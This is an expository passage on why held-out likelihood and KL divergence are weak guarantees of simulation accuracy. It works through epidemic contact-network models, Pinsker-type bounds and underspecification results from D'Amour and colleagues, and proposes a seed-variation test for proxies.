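With real data, nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody knows the entropy. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that KL therefore can't be estimated in general. For data such as words or contacts, the entropy can't be negative, so the NLL is an upper limit on KL, but that limit can be very high. The Erdős-Rényi model scores about 0.144 per pair on the Dublin gallery network, or about 2,900 log units over all 20,100 pairs. If that were a held-out score, the KL could be anywhere from 0 to 2,900. KL can be estimated when a small language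 model is trained to copy a larger one, because the larger model's probabilities are available.

Comparing two models is easier because the entropy is the same for both and cancels. The difference between their held-out NLLs therefore estimates the difference between their KLs, and with enough data, held-out likelihood ranks the models correctly by KL. In-sample scores, like those of Ahmad and Xu, don't have this property, because a model that memorised its data would have an in-sample NLL of zero, which is below the entropy.

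### How a small KL limits simulation error

Suppose an officer cares about an outcome scaled from 0 to 1, such as the share of a school infected. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in its simulated average:

error in the average ≤ √(KL / 2)

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof. It starts with a single event, such as an outbreak that infects more than half the school. Let the event's true probability be p and the model's be q. If the officer records only whether the event happened, she throws information away, and this can never increase KL. What remains is the KL of a yes-or-no outcome, which equals

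∫ (p − x) / [x(1 − x)] dx, from q to p

Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 4 × (p − q)²/2, or 2(p − q)². So p and q differ by at most √(KL/2). The same limit applies to the difference in average outcomes when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, because the average then equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

For Ana and Ben, the limit is 0.101 and the actual error is 0.10, so the limit can be very close to the error. The inequality also applies to epidemics simulated on the networks. If the officer simulates the same disease on the model's networks and on real ones, the KL between the two sets of outbreaks can't exceed the KL between the two sets of networks.

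The KL of a whole sequence is the sum of its one-step KLs, each averaged over true histories. One-step prediction tests measure these KLs plus the unknown entropy of the data. If the total KL is small, simulation error is limited even when the model is fed its own output. For example, a model with an average KL of 0.0002 per step has a total of 0.02 after 100 steps, so its simulated average for any quantity on a 0-to-1 scale is off by at most 0.1. Centaur probably simulates worse than it predicts because modest errors per choice add up over a session to a total too large for this bound to limit the error.

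Once KL reaches 2, Pinsker's inequality allows an error of 1, which is no limit at all. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber bound for larger values:

error in the average ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

This always stays below 1, and it is the tighter of the two when KL is above about 1.6. These are the best guarantees from either formula:

| Total KL | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
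| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 4.61 | 0.995 |

### The cost of a guarantee

To guarantee an error below 0.1, the officer needs a total KL below 0.02. In the Dublin network of 201 people, that limit is about one millionth of a log unit per pair. The average gap between Ahmad and Xu's degree model and their block model is 0.008 log units per pair, about 8,000 times the limit.

She couldn't confirm that a model met this standard either. Even if contacts in the Dublin gallery were independent and equally likely for every pair, a single network's score would vary by about 0.004 per pair by chance. She would need about 18 million such networks to measure the total score over all pairs to within 0.02, and would still have to know the entropy.

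The guarantee is even less useful for the comparison Ahmad and Xu made. Their target was one recorded network rather than the range of networks a place might produce. A single fixed network has no entropy, so the KL equals the model's entire NLL, which is 2,900 log units for the Erdős-Rényi model in Dublin.

Long texts have the same problem. Chen and colleagues study some very simple language models that have only one adjustable number, whereas a real language model has billions. They prove that even for these simple models, the total KL can easily be at least H/(4n), where H is the length of the text and n is the number of training examples. For texts of 1,000 tokens, lowering this bound to 0.02 takes 12,500 examples.

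But these are worst-case limits, and a model that doesn't meet them can still simulate well, because most of a network model's errors have little effect on how many people fall ill. The Erdős-Rényi model did well on one of the American high-school networks, although its KL was surely enormous.

### A good score with terrible simulations

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a model that shows how little a good likelihood can guarantee. It draws from a good simulator p 1% of the time and from noise q the other 99%. Its log-likelihood is

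log[0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The model therefore scores at most log 100, or 4.61 log units, below the good simulator. For the 201-person network, this is at most 0.00023 per pair, too small to show up in scores reported to three decimal places, like Ahmad and Xu's.

Suppose the noise is a coin flip that decides whether each pair of visitors had contact. In 99% of simulated networks, each visitor to the Dublin gallery would then have about 100 contacts instead of 6.6. Suppose also that the good simulator correctly predicts that an outbreak infects 30% of visitors on average, and that the disease infects everyone in the noisy networks. The mixture then predicts an average of 99.3% infected.

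The mixture scores well because a few real entries are enough to identify the component that fits. Suppose the good simulator gives each observed entry a probability of 0.9 and the coin flip gives it 0.5. Each entry then multiplies the odds in favour of the good simulator by 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 99, are about even after eight entries, and exceed 100 to 1 after sixteen. After that, the mixture predicts almost exactly as the good simulator does. A free run has no real data to correct it, so a simulation that starts by producing noise continues to do so.

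Theis and colleagues show that the mixture could still classify images or fill in missing pixels about as well as the good component alone, because in these tasks it receives part of a real image.

It could also work for best-of-N sampling. Out of 300 draws, at least one comes from the good simulator 95% of the time, and a reliable checker could find it. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of search depends on coverage, which measures how rarely the model gives a real answer less than 1/N of its true probability. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, so it can improve while the worst cases get worse. In one of their experiments, on a graph reasoning task, KL fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. When the model had many attempts at each problem, coverage predicted success better than KL did. An officer can't use best-of-N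 because she needs the right mix of large and small outbreaks, not one realistic example.

Nobody would build this mixture on purpose, and an officer who looked at a few simulated networks would notice the problem immediately. The example proves that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good simulations, but it doesn't show how often real models fail this way.

### A terrible score with good simulations

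It is just as easy to construct a model that simulates well but has a poor held-out likelihood. Theis and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that stores training images and returns one at random. Its images look perfect, but its likelihood on new images is very poor. An officer could build a similar table from 50 recorded days of school contacts. Outbreaks simulated on days drawn at random from the table might be very realistic, but the table assigns zero probability to every new day, so its held-out NLL is infinite.

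A much smaller mistake can have the same effect. Suppose one pupil in 1,000 is absent on a given day, and a modeller has records of 1,000 pupil-days. There is a 37% chance that the records contain no absences, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of the absence rate is zero. The KL is then infinite because the model assigns zero probability to absences, which do occur, but its error in the attendance rate is only 0.1 percentage points.

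Poor scores can also come from the way researchers estimate likelihood. When they can't calculate a model's likelihood, they sometimes draw samples from the model, place a small bell curve around each one and score the test data on the result. Theis and colleagues tested this method on images of handwritten digits. A simple model based on clustering scored 313, better than the 243 scored by real images.

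### Why the score and the simulation disagree

There are three main reasons why a model with a good likelihood can simulate badly. It may have a small average error that matters a great deal to the outcome. It may contain parameters that the data can't determine. Or someone may use it under an intervention or optimisation that the data don't cover. Many of the cases involve more than one of these:

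| Case | Cause | What the score missed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and block models | Small average error | People with many contacts |
| Early epidemic curves | Undetermined parameters | How long people are infectious |
| Recalibrated epidemic models | Undetermined parameters, uncovered use | Who is still susceptible; effects of lockdown |
| Memory in contact data | Small average error, undetermined parameters | Timing of contacts; who started them |
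| Choosing whom to vaccinate | Uncovered use | People who connect groups |
| Centaur's free runs | Small average error | Occasional changes of strategy |
| Taxi routes | Small average error, uncovered use | Errors late in long rides; detours |
| Robot planners and reward models | Uncovered use | Options that a search finds |
| Language models' validation loss | Small average error, uncovered use | Single tasks; fine-tuning |

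A model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about one person. The busiest visitor in Dublin had 21 contacts, about three times the average. Suppose a model is right about everyone else but predicts an average number of contacts for this visitor. Its log-likelihood falls by only about 0.0005 per pair, but the total loss of about 10.5 log units is far too large for a useful guarantee. Checking the feature of interest directly can catch such errors, for instance by comparing the highest degrees in the real and simulated networks. More data can also help if the model is flexible enough to use them.

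Estimating an undetermined parameter requires a different kind of data, because more of the same doesn't help. A badge record doesn't show who initiated each contact, however long it runs, and Tizzani found that this inflates estimates of tie memory by 28% to 45%. Pinsker's inequality remains true in these cases, but it limits simulation error only for outcomes that can be calculated from the data being scored. For an early case curve, those outcomes include the first month of the epidemic but not its peak.

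In the high school, Tizzani's full model produced outbreaks that were too small. The timing errors described earlier are a likelier cause than the missing initiators, because the estimates of node and tie memory had a correlation of only +0.24 at the school, much weaker than in the simulated contacts.

Pinsker's inequality doesn't apply to uses the data don't cover, because the KL weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data. Suppose a robot takes a certain action once in a million recorded steps, and the model's prediction for that action has a KL of 5. This adds only 0.000005 to the average. If a planner then chooses the action every time, the KL per step becomes 5. The planner bound from Wei and colleagues includes a second term for this reason. They also note that if a model is too simple for its environment, its error may never reach zero, even with unlimited data.

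### A test for any proxy

A developer can find out whether a proxy is good enough for her purpose without knowing which cause is at work:

1. Collect several models whose proxy scores are so close that she would normally treat them as equal. Training the same model again with different random seeds is the easiest way.
2. Put each model to its intended use, such as simulating an outbreak with half the classes closed.
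3. Compare the spread of the results with sampling noise, meaning the differences she would expect between repeated tests of a single model.
4. Compare the spread with the overall relation between the proxy and the results, using models with very different scores.

If the spread is much larger than the noise, the proxy isn't enough to choose between these models. The overall relation shows whether the proxy is still useful for larger differences.

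This is close to the procedure that D'Amour and colleagues used on image classifiers. They trained a standard network called ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed. The fifty classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They did the same with 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, and then tested all the classifiers on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. These are the averages, with standard deviations in percentage points:

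| Test images | ResNet-50 | Standard deviation | BiT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 classifiers' accuracies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of the fifty classifiers would recognise about 25% of pixelated images and the worst about 14%. The test uses 50,000 images, so the random choice of images accounts for a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain this spread.

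Among the fifty classifiers, ordinary accuracy was at best weakly correlated with accuracy on any of the distorted sets. This alone doesn't show that ordinary accuracy is a poor proxy, because even an excellent proxy would correlate weakly with results among models whose scores are nearly identical. But the fifty also vary more on pixelated images than a comparison with BiT would predict. BiT is 10.3 points better than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and 35.8 points better on pixelated ones, or about 3.5 points for every point of ordinary accuracy. At that rate, the fifty classifiers' standard deviation of 0.11 points in ordinary accuracy would produce a spread of about 0.4 points on pixelated images, but the actual spread is 2.4. Two kinds of model are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that ordinary accuracy is a good reason to prefer BiT to ResNet-50 and almost no help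 in choosing among the fifty.

Whether the choice of classifier matters depends on the intended use. A developer who expects only changes in brightness could pick any of the fifty, since their accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point. The spread on ObjectNet was also small, but D'Amour and colleagues found that chance was unlikely to explain it. If errors fell randomly among the classifiers, accuracy would vary as much as they observed only 0.2% of the time on ObjectNet, compared with 20% of the time on ordinary images. Despite their similar accuracies, the classifiers also gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

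Comparing the spread with noise can also prevent a false alarm. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a classifier of skin conditions ten times and found that its accuracy varied more for two skin types than it did overall. When they shuffled the skin types among the patients, a spread as large as the real one appeared 29% of the time for one type and 3% of the time for the other. The first spread could easily be chance, and even the second is weak evidence because they tested four skin types.

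Using different input variables, like changing the random seed, can produce models with equal scores. To predict eye pressure from genes, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people of other backgrounds. The correlation between a model's accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

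An officer could do the same with contact networks. She could fit block models with different numbers of communities, keep those with nearly equal held-out likelihoods, and simulate the same outbreak on networks generated from each. Five models would be enough to reveal a large spread in predicted outbreak sizes, but they would estimate the standard deviation only to within about a third. If one model predicts 20 infections on average and another predicts 60, she can tell that at least one is badly wrong without knowing the true outbreak size.

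Agreement among the models is less conclusive, because they may all share a flaw. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. Retraining it with new seeds would probably reproduce the fault each time, because the marks also help on held-out images from the same clinics. Retraining also produces only some of the models that fit equally well, so behaviour may vary more than the test suggests.

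### Are simulation tests worth the trouble?

One objection to these tests is that they take too much computation. This is rarely a serious problem for epidemics, because simulating thousands of outbreaks among a few hundred people takes little computing power. Each test of a reward model, however, requires training a whole chatbot, so a developer should first discard the candidates with the worst held-out scores. For language models, Chen and colleagues also propose a tournament that compares saved checkpoints with one another, which takes less computation. In their graph reasoning task, the tournament selected better checkpoints for repeated attempts than choosing the lowest KL did.

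A simulation test also covers only the outcomes that someone thought to measure. In the Swiss office, a model could predict outbreak size well but poorly predict who would infect the most colleagues. A small enough KL would limit the error in every such outcome. No realistic model of a contact network has a KL that small, so the officer has to choose outcomes to suit her decision. If she is deciding which classes to close, she should compare simulated closures, not just outbreaks in a normal week.

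The most serious objection is that people can over-optimise a simulation test like any other score. Suppose 100 models are equally accurate, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The top-scoring model will look about 5 points better than it is. The officer can avoid this by using some days of data to choose the model and other days to measure its error.

Comparing simulations with new days may not expose a model that has memorised its data, however. The table of 50 recorded school days would predict outbreak size well for a new day that resembled the old ones. Its held-out likelihood would show at once that it can't produce any network outside the table, just as a few simulations would expose the mixture that is 99% noise. The officer should therefore check both the likelihood and the simulations, even if her decision depends only on the simulations.
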